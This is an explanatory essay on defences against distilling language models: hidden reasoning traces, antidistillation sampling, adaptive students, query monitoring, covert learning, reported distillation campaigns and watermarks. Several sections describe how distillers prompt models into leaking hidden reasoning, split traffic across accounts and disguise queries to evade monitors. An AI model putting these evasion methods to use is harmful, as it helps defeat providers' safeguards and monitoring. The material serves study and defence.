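OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide the full traces of their main models and show users a summary. According to the research blog Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. Summaries also reduce waiting time, as Libon and colleagues point out, so a provider may have more than one motive. They add that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed two defences. One summarises what the model writes between tool calls. The other adds descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions, which presumably makes the records less useful to copy.

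Hiding a reasoning trace works only if users cannot prompt the model into repeating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises later figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

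O'Shei, a software blogger, objects to the practice because users pay for the hidden tokens, and anyone running an AI agent on a long task needs to see when it starts to go wrong. A trace is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but O'Shei argues that it often gives the earliest warning. When users can read less of the trace, an agent that has stopped following instructions can run for longer before anyone notices.

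A summary teaches a student model less than the full trace does, but it still teaches something. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, and those that received exact traces did better than those that received high-level summaries. The difference remained after a small amount of further training. Allouah and colleagues trained students on summaries from commercial models and found that these students also improved noticeably.

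### Shifting the teacher's choice of words

Some providers may want to show a model's reasoning but make it worse as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the teacher is writing. The teacher has many acceptable continuations at each token, and the method makes it more likely to choose those that would harm a student model trained on them.

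The owner doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It also chooses a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and a way of measuring the proxy's error on it. The teacher then gives each possible next token x the score

log p_T(x) ÷ τ + λ × Δ(x),

and picks a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Here p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability for x and τ is the temperature. The number Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would increase the proxy's error, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the teacher writes normally.

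Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λ × Δ is 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, the second word's probability rises to about 64%. The same bonus makes a one-in-a-million word 2.7 times as likely, but the word stays extremely rare, which is how the method tries to keep the text sensible.

Computing Δ directly would be hopeless, because the owner would have to retrain and retest the proxy for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights increases its error fastest. Training the proxy on x moves its weights in another direction, the one that makes x more likely. The training does harm to the extent that these two directions overlap, and the overlap is the same whichever direction one starts from. So instead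 of training on x and measuring the error, the owner can move the weights slightly along g and measure how much more likely x becomes:

Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] ÷ ε,

where θ stands for the proxy's weights and ε is a small number, 0.0001 in their tests. The owner computes g once and stores two copies of the proxy, one normal and one slightly worsened. Running both copies gives Δ for the whole vocabulary at once. Words that the worsened copy prefers get a bonus.

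### What the defence costs the teacher

The teacher in the tests was a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, so the defence had to work on a student from a different family. All three solved maths problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

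Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with making the teacher write more randomly, which any provider can do to spoil its traces. The teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the more random traces left the student worse than it had been without distillation, whereas antidistillation sampling had this effect while the teacher still got 70% right.

That is a large improvement on a poor alternative. Allouah and colleagues later measured the same teacher at 87% on GSM8K without any defence, so at 70% it makes more than twice as many mistakes. The hospital using the diagnostic model would be unlikely to accept this to protect the developer's sales. Milder settings reduce accuracy less but also give less protection.

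The protection also depends on which task the owner chooses. An owner who chooses maths has no particular reason to expect the altered text to harm a student model that is learning to write contracts.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a method that rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is finished, either to make it less useful for training or to add a watermark that later shows up in student models. Allouah and colleagues found that this defence could make traces considerably less readable. DOGe retrains only the teacher's last layer, so that its outputs differ as much as possible from what a proxy student would write.

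### A game between teacher and student

The early tests of these defences assumed a passive student, which trains equally on every trace it receives. A real distiller can inspect the traces first and treat those with sound reasoning differently from those that repeat one word for half a page. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe distillation as a game in which the student adapts to the defence.

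The game involves three ways of distributing probability over possible outputs y to a prompt x:

- π_ref is the original teacher.
- π_rel is the defended teacher that users actually see.
- π_eff is the mixture of outputs that the student effectively trains on, after giving some more weight than others.

A function v(x, y) measures how much an output helps the student. The teacher wants to make the average of v small, and the student wants to make it large:

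min over π_rel, then max over π_eff, of the average of v(x, y).

The defended teacher has to stay within a distance ε of the original, or its answers would be useless to customers. The student has to stay within a distance ρ of the released outputs, because it can reweight the answers it received but cannot invent new ones. Distance here means KL divergence, a standard measure that heavily penalises outputs the starting distribution would almost never produce. For a passive student, ρ is zero.

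Allouah and colleagues prove that each side has a simple best response to a fixed opponent. The student should multiply the probability of each output by an amount that grows exponentially with its value, and the teacher should divide by such an amount:

π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) × exp(η v(x, y)),

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(−λ v(x, y)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the limits ρ and ε determine η and λ.

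For example, suppose the original teacher produces two kinds of trace equally often, a helpful kind with value 1 and a useless kind with value 0. A teacher with λ = 2 cuts the helpful kind to about 12% of its output, so a passive student trains mostly on useless traces. But a student with η = 2 gives each helpful trace about 7.4 times the weight of a useless one, and the two kinds count equally again. Whenever η equals λ, the two exponentials cancel and the student learns as it would have without the defence. Exact cancellation requires the student to judge value as the teacher does and to collect enough of the rarer helpful traces, so in practice the recovery is only partial.

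### A cheaper defence from the same formula

The teacher's best response turns any measure of value into a defence. If v is the estimated effect of training on a student's error, the formula gives the principle behind antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues wanted something cheaper, so they took v to be the gap between the teacher and a proxy student:

v(x, y) = log π_ref(y | x) − log π_stu(y | x).

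An output has a high value by this measure if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, which suggests that the teacher knows something the proxy doesn't. Substituting this into the formula gives

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) × π_stu(y | x)^λ.

The released model is a Product of Experts, a blend of the teacher and a weaker model that stands in for the student. This defence makes the teacher's outputs a little more like the student's. Suppose only two next steps are possible, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 90% while the weaker model gives it 30%. At λ = 0.5, which weights the two models equally, the blend gives the right step about 66%.

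Allouah and colleagues compared the two defences using the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. Their adaptive student could only reweight traces it already had. It asked no further questions and rewrote nothing. The results at comparable levels of teacher accuracy were:

| Problems | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
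|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product of Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

Against antidistillation sampling, adapting raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% in relative terms on both sets of problems, for example from 34% to 52% on GSM8K. Against the Product of Experts, the gain was 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH, although the MATH results varied a good deal between runs.

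On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. It lowered a passive student's accuracy by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only 5. Against an adaptive student, a provider would therefore lose about as much accuracy as it took away, and would use almost three times as much computing time.

The Product of Experts does slightly better than antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, takes much less computation, and leaves the reasoning more readable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and the Product of Experts received more high scores on both sets of problems. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source differed from the model's grades by 0.4 points on average.

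The adaptive student was deliberately weak, so Allouah and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on what a distiller can recover.

### Queries, prompts and the interface

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K against distillers with different resources. They want every test of a defence to state three details: the total number of queries (the query budget, Q), the number of different prompts (the data budget, D), and the interface profile, which includes how the service processes the model's output.

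Different things limit Q and D, though researchers often treat them as one number. Money and account limits restrict Q. D depends on how many good questions the distiller can find or write, and the distiller can ask the teacher the same question several times. The distiller's own computing doesn't count towards either budget because the provider cannot control it.

In the original test, the distiller had 5,231 problems and asked the teacher about each one once. Even within those limits, simple cleanup of the collected text raised the student above its undistilled level at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. So some of the reported protection depended on the distiller training on obviously damaged text without looking at it.

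The distiller's query budget also mattered. At the three mildest settings, a distiller with twice as many queries as problems got a student almost as good as one trained on an undefended teacher. Libon and colleagues argue that this budget is modest, because the defence makes ordinary users repeat their queries too. If a teacher solved each problem with a 70% chance per attempt, an honest user would need 1.43 attempts on average. The same allowance would give the distiller about 7,500 queries for its 5,231 problems. When the researchers estimated the allowance from the teacher's actual results, it was enough for the student's performance to recover almost completely at the stronger settings, because those settings force users to retry more often.

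Libon and colleagues then let users write the opening of the model's response, which raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points at every query budget. With larger budgets, the student recovered almost fully at every setting tested in this range. DeepSeek's service offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A defence that works behind one company's interface may therefore fail behind another's. Libon and colleagues studied only one defence on one set of problems, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

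The results are more discouraging for the developer of a released artefact, who usually can't limit queries or change the interface of copies already downloaded. The program also has to produce the reasoning on the user's machine before hiding or altering it. Unless obfuscation or secure hardware protects that step, a user could read the full trace from memory, or remove the defence as Cheng and colleagues' attacker removes a permission check.

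### Students that keep training

Distillation is often only one stage in training a reasoning model. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to problems with checkable solutions and is trained to make the successful answers more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies tested the student straight after distillation. They argue that a serious competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

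In a comparison on the same maths questions, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation widened the range of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed the first time. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on any such success, but it has nothing to reinforce if the student never solves the problem.

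A student can therefore look bad after distillation and still have learned what it needs. To test this, Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 1.5 billion weights and trained a student with half a billion. The three defence levels they tested cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

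Immediately after distillation, the defence appeared to work, because students trained on altered traces did worse than one trained on normal traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% levels had almost caught up. They did better than a model given reinforcement learning without distillation, so the altered traces had still helped them. Only the 86% level did lasting damage, but at that level the teacher was so bad that the student had little to learn from it and customers would have had little reason to use it.

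Javaheri and colleagues also examined summaries, the defence that the large providers use. They reconstructed approximate reasoning traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then trained students on these traces. The reconstructions only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden reasoning, not match it. After reinforcement learning, the gains were similar to those from full traces. The researchers showed their results to all three companies, which approved publication.

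In OpenAI's comparison, by contrast, students still did better with exact traces after further training. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and its tasks were coding and security instead of maths. A long programming task may also depend on details that a summary leaves out and that are hard to reconstruct.

Javaheri and colleagues had limited computing power, so they applied reinforcement learning after distillation only to students with at most 3 billion weights. A much larger student might not recover to the same extent. Their evidence also comes only from maths, where a program can check each answer. Many requests to language models, such as those for legal advice or a tactful letter, have no answer key, so a distiller may find it harder to repair a damaged student in those subjects. The experiments do show that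 a test which stops after distillation can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

### Is every useful answer also a useful lesson?

Some of these findings suggest that any output useful to a user must also be useful for training a student model. Javaheri and colleagues come close to this claim when they conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct approximate traces. In their example, deleting steps from a mathematical proof would spoil it both for a researcher who wants it for a paper and for a distiller who wants it for a training set.

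A useful answer doesn't always teach a student model much. Outputs of a pseudorandom function and isolated facts, such as politicians' birth dates, teach a student almost nothing about other answers. A customer asking about his car may be satisfied with "999,000 miles", which teaches much less than the full calculation. So a provider can sometimes withhold the most instructive part of an output and still give the customer what he needs.

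A provider has much less room to change or withhold outputs when the customer is paying for the reasoning itself. A pupil wants to see the working, a programmer wants the whole program, and a doctor would be unwise to act on a diagnosis without an explanation. In these cases, a student model could train on the same text that the customer needs.

Short outputs can also be valuable to a distiller. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. A grade contains no reasoning, but a distiller can use it to train a model to repeat its better attempts. A final answer to a maths problem can serve the same purpose, because the distiller can check attempts against it. Hiding reasoning traces does not prevent either use.

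The claim is best understood as a tendency that grows stronger with more demanding tasks. None of the published defences have avoided this so far. In Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K test, the teacher lost about as much accuracy as the adaptive student did. In Javaheri and colleagues' test, the only lasting protection came from a teacher that had become nearly useless. These results cover particular methods on maths problems and do not prove that a better method is impossible.

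### Making distillation more expensive

A defender can reply that this standard is too high, because a defence can be useful without stopping every distiller. If it makes copying a model expensive enough, a competitor may decide to train its own. Libon and colleagues allow for this kind of success by judging a defence against the price of the distiller's next-best alternative. According to Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning takes more computation than any other stage after a language model's initial training, so a defence that forces a distiller to do more of it does make copying more expensive.

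The reply is most convincing for distillers with small budgets. The hospital's software team might fine-tune a student once, find it disappointing, and give up. A large AI company would probably run reinforcement learning anyway, so the defence would add little to its costs.

As the earlier example showed, a distiller that stands to save $50 million can easily afford to pay two or three times as much for answers. The defence also raises the provider's costs on every request, because the provider applies it to honest customers as well. If the provider spends $100 million a year generating answers, and that cost rises in proportion to computing time, then at the overheads measured on GSM8K, antidistillation sampling would add $193 million a year and the Product of Experts would add $64 million. The provider would also lose revenue from any customers who leave because the answers are worse.

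Withholding traces does better by this measure. It leaves the final answer intact and needs little extra computing beyond writing the summary, but customers lose some ability to check the model's work. Anthropic also has early evidence that its newer safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. A provider would reduce these drawbacks further if it could apply its defences only to the accounts that are distilling. Javaheri and colleagues also suggest exploring defences that work on whole batches of answers instead of single ones.

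## Telling distillers from ordinary users

A provider that wants to use its defences only against distillers has to know which accounts are distilling. Customers usually identify themselves with an access key, a secret string that their software sends with every request. The key shows which account to bill, but not who wrote the question or what will happen to the answer. In the hospital example, the doctors and the software team might send their requests with the same key.

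Several people can share a key, and one person can get around a per-account limit by holding many keys. If a provider allows each account 200 answers a day, collecting 10,000 answers takes 50 days with one account but only a day with 50. Some distillers may never contact the provider. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on a hosted model collects many questions and answers, and anyone who buys them gets training data without an account.

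A developer who releases a model and issues permission tokens has even less evidence for identifying distillers, because in Cheng and colleagues' scheme the developer never sees the questions. Monitoring is therefore mainly an option for hosted models.

### Watching the questions

Payment details, network addresses and device information can link accounts belonging to the same distiller. If the distiller hides those links, the provider can still examine the queries. Someone trying to map the boundary between two image categories may submit many slightly altered copies of one picture, so a detector can look for unusual patterns in an account's consecutive queries. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), how well such monitoring works varies a good deal with the attack, the model and its legitimate users.

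Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, describe a cat-and-mouse sequence of attacks and defences, with no rigorous guarantee for either side. In 2023, Karchmer studied whether any defence that works by analysing queries could have one. Two properties matter:

- Completeness. Ordinary customers can use the model freely.
- Soundness. The defence catches people who try to copy the model and stops them from succeeding.

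Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A provider can make its defence complete by serving everyone, or sound by serving nobody.

A defence with both properties would protect some models. For example, the noisy parity problem described earlier is easy for someone who can choose the questions but, experts believe, very hard for someone who sees only random ones. If ordinary customers asked random questions, and the provider could cut off anyone whose questions looked different, a copier would have to solve the hard version.

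### Making chosen questions look random

Canetti and Karchmer showed how a learner can ask useful questions that look random to anyone watching, a method they call covert learning. Their opening example is a biologist who has to run her experiments in public but wants nobody else to learn from them.

Suppose a model takes eight bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of the second and fifth bits is 1. A learner who doesn't know which positions matter could find them with eight queries, each setting a different bit to 1 and the rest to 0. For example, 01000000 returns 1, which shows that the second bit matters. But a monitor would easily notice these queries, since random strings rarely contain exactly one 1.

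The learner can start with random questions instead and keep the answers. Suppose 10110010 gave 0 and 01100101 gave 1. Combining both of these with 01000000 bit by bit, using the ⊕ operation, produces 10010111, which looks like one more random string. The model's answer to it is 0. With parity functions, the answer to a combination of questions is the combination of their answers, so the learner calculates

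0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1

and has the answer to 01000000 without submitting it.

A monitor that knew which random questions the learner had used could undo the disguise. In the full scheme, the learner secretly selects from a long list of random questions and flips a few bits of the result at random. The monitor would have to find the selection despite the flipped bits, which is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. The difficulty of LPN is also one of the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation.

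The flipped bits can spoil an answer. Canetti and Karchmer show that a learner can still recover noisy parity functions if the noise is low enough. They also extend the method to small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the input. For these trees, the learner can't rely on any single answer, but it can combine all the answers to find which small groups of input bits matter most, and then build a good approximation of the tree.

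Their privacy guarantee resembles the definition of virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. Given only random examples of the function, an efficient simulator must be able to produce a record of questions and answers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the learner's real one. The monitor therefore learns no more from watching than it could from random examples.

### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer used covert learning to prove a limit on defences that watch queries. Suppose the model can be computed by a decision tree whose size is polynomial in the number of input bits. If learning parity with noise (LPN) is subexponentially hard, no efficient defence of this kind that satisfies a basic form of completeness for the model can also be sound.

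The reasoning is as follows:

1. Completeness requires the defence to serve a customer whose questions are random.
2. Nobody can efficiently tell the covert learner's questions from random ones.
3. If the defence refused the covert learner noticeably more often than the customer, the defence would itself be an efficient way to tell them apart, and so would break the LPN assumption.
4. The defence therefore serves the covert learner, who copies the model.

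The learner doesn't need to know how the monitor works to carry out the attack, and it chooses all its questions in advance, so keeping the monitor's method secret would not help the provider.

The theorem does not directly cover language models, because it concerns small decision trees over bits, whose users send random strings. Combining the question "What causes anaemia?" with random text to disguise it would produce gibberish, and the answer would be gibberish too. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions in which each input bit is independent, but only for functions that depend on very few of the bits. The words in a sentence are far from independent. The theorem also concerns only what a monitor can learn from queries, whereas a real provider can see payments and network addresses.

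Someone distilling a language model may not need to disguise their queries, because ordinary questions about medicine or programming already make good training examples, whereas someone copying a classifier might want strange inputs.

### Hiding among real users

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies this problem with real chat traffic. In its setting, the provider has already failed to link the accounts by other means and must decide from the questions alone whether a group of accounts is working together. The main difficulty is that ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts.

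One of Khilar's results applies to any kind of model. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like a distillation campaign in a fraction π of weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability β will also flag that group with probability β when it appears, which produces false alarms in at least πβ of all weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

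β ≤ α ÷ π.

With α at 1% and π at 20%, the test can detect the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. Campaigns that forward real users' requests may come close to this case, and Khilar notes that Anthropic has reported such campaigns.

The provider can eventually detect a campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, but smaller differences take longer to detect. Khilar estimates how many useful prompts, such as maths questions, a distiller could send from accounts that the provider already watches. About 1.48% of ordinary prompts in the data were useful, so ordinary users sending 1,640 queries a week would send about 291 useful prompts over 12 weeks. The distiller could add only about 51 more without becoming detectable. A distiller that needs thousands of maths answers would have to take longer or use many more accounts.

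To test detectors, Khilar took about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot, and replaced 50 ordinary accounts each week with 50 accounts run by a simulated distiller. The distiller's accounts sent no more queries than typical users did. One detector looked for a group of accounts that concentrated on the same topic, and another tested whether the week's traffic as a whole had shifted. The shares of weeks in which they caught each campaign were:

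| What the 50 accounts asked | Group detector | Whole-traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 71% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 46% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow range of topics | 12% | 4% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms in weeks without a campaign | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. Khilar tested the finished system once, on 17 later weeks not used in its design. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. An improved detector, which checks whether accounts move in the same direction, caught campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks even when the distiller mixed in natural prompts.

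These figures probably overstate what a large provider could achieve. The distiller's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts, depending on the test, but would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When the distiller controlled 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The detectors were also much less effective when a campaign started slowly, because its traffic became part of their baseline for normal use.

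The detector picks up a coordinated change of topic rather than distillation. When Khilar simulated groups of 3 or 10 ordinary accounts running a standard set of school maths problems, as a customer might do to compare models, the detector flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillers. A hospital that tests a new version of the diagnostic model on thousands of old cases could look just as suspicious.

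Khilar also trained small students on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign. Students trained on the campaigns that escaped every detector improved at most 42% as much as those trained on an easily detected campaign. So monitoring made distillation less effective even when it didn't catch the distiller, though the figure might differ for a larger student or another subject.

Combining questions with other evidence worked much better. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for example through shared payment details, the method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. Khilar also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds for flagging accounts, so a real provider would do worse.

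### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped a campaign that spread its exchanges evenly across the accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
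|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and according to its post the companies reached the model through commercial proxy services. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours.

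The questions gave Anthropic some evidence. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business customer might do. It looked suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But to identify the company responsible, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says some of Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

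The US government made broader accusations in September 2026. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

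The agencies say the companies use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They say the companies also check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. If the agencies are right, the companies already behave somewhat like the adaptive students that Allouah and colleagues describe.

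Both sets of accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips, which it already supported. It described its evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The agencies judge it likely, but not certain, that the Chinese government knew.

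Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. This mismatch is a reason to treat the details with caution, though it does not show that the campaigns never happened.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much distillation contributed to a company's model. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's post, while the agencies say that distillation makes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. Both statements could be true, since the agencies' statement covers several providers and a longer period.

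Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which a provider can't establish from the text of a question alone.

### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

In October 2026, Anthropic announced new defences that focus on Claude's hidden reasoning, which is more useful than a summary for training a student model. Anthropic ties protected reasoning to the organisation that requested it, so other customers cannot use it. It also runs classifiers that try to recognise requests meant to extract reasoning, and blocks the requests they flag.

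The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) says that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Anthropic compares the system's strength to that of its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. The newsletter weijinresearch reports that researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in how providers protected encrypted reasoning, and that the providers have since mitigated them.

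Anthropic's reported 90% to 99% fall in harvested data appears to be measured in reasoning tokens. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company says the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is the same range.

This is a large reduction, but the figure does not measure how many final answers distillers still collect. It also includes only the extraction Anthropic recognises, so a campaign that looks like ordinary use would not appear in the total before or after the change. The figure does not measure how well students perform, either. Javaheri and colleagues got useful training data from summaries and answers alone, and Baral and colleagues improved a student with 594 traces.

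The remaining share could also amount to many exchanges. One per cent of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would be 130,000, nearly as many as in the whole DeepSeek campaign.

### What mistakes cost ordinary customers

The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they receive no answer. This charge makes repeated probing more expensive for distillers, but it also makes customers pay when the provider wrongly blocks a legitimate request.

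A false positive rate of 0.1% can affect many people at a large service. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them from distillers, and its classifier catches 99% of the distillers' requests. It would correctly block 990 requests and wrongly block about 10,000, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would mostly ban honest customers. It would need more evidence before banning an account, such as repeated flags or links to other suspicious accounts.

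The mistakes also affect some users more than others. An AI agent may send 200 requests while it works on one programming task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 18% of such tasks would be blocked at least once. A developer whose work happens to resemble distillation, for instance because it involves long reasoning or thousands of similar prompts, could be blocked much more often than average.

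The agencies instead recommend responding to suspected distillation by subtly making the answers less useful. A distiller may take longer to notice this than a block. But an ordinary customer misidentified as a distiller would not notice it, and a doctor could rely on an answer that the provider had deliberately made worse. A customer whose request is wrongly blocked can at least see that something has gone wrong.

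### Making questions cost computation

A provider can also increase the computation that distillation requires without banning anyone. Under calibrated proof-of-work, a user's computer has to solve a puzzle before the user can read the model's answer. A typical puzzle is to find a number whose hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, so the provider can set the difficulty precisely.

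A provider can make users solve a computational puzzle before they see the model's answers. It sets the puzzle's difficulty according to how much the user's queries reveal about the model, which it estimates with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output discloses. "Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work" reports that this can multiply the computation needed for extraction by up to 100, while regular users need at most about twice as much. The proof of work leaves the model and its answers unchanged.

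The extra work may still cost a distiller very little. Suppose an ordinary query takes one second, while a distiller must spend 100 seconds of processor time on the puzzle for each answer. The hospital's software team would need 1 million seconds of processor time, or about 278 hours, to collect its 10,000 answers. At 5 cents per processor-hour, that costs about $14, and the team could finish in under three hours with 100 processors.

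Calibrating puzzle difficulty also depends on telling informative queries from ordinary ones. A distiller who asks a language model the same questions as everyone else would get the same easy puzzles, and one who splits queries across many accounts could keep the amount revealed to each account low. Proof-of-work is more useful against attacks that need millions of unusual queries, such as those on image classifiers.

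### Finding evidence in the student

A provider that can't identify distillers while they collect answers may still be able to recognise a student model they trained. A mark in the teacher's file does not carry over to the student, so the evidence has to come from the answers.

A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words. For example, the provider can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each token and make the model slightly favour one half. A reader will not notice the bias, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias.

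Suppose 52% of the tokens in a suspected student's output are favoured ones, compared with 50% for an unrelated model. In 100 tokens, this difference could easily be chance. In 10,000 tokens, it is four standard deviations, and the probability of it arising by chance is about 1 in 30,000 if the tokens are independent.

Fingerprinting can work without changing the teacher's answers. The provider asks the suspected student a set of diagnostic questions and measures how closely its answers agree with the teacher's. It has to compare that level of agreement with the level for unrelated models, because two models can agree for reasons other than distillation, such as similar training data.

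A distiller can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Earlier tests often checked only whether the rewritten text still contained the mark. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that rewriting might also make the text less useful for training, so they train a new student on the rewritten answers and measure both the mark and the student's ability.

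The benchmark covers six ways of extracting a model and ten defences, including three watermarking methods and one fingerprinting method. The defence tests use a Qwen model with 72 billion weights as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student, usually with 1,000 queries. The rewriting tests either paraphrase the marked answers or translate them from English into French and back.

Liu and colleagues found that how well a defence works depends on the extraction method. A watermark that survives simple fine-tuning may therefore be harder to detect in a student model trained another way. They also found that weakening the watermark can make the student less capable and less like its teacher. A distiller who wants to hide the source of the training answers may have to accept a worse student, though some may think that worthwhile.

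Even a clear mark does not prove who collected the answers. People post chatbot answers on websites, and a company that trains on text from the web could pick up some of the bias without opening an account. A model trained on transcripts bought from a reseller would show the same mark as one trained on answers collected through 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The provider would need account records or other evidence to tell these cases apart.

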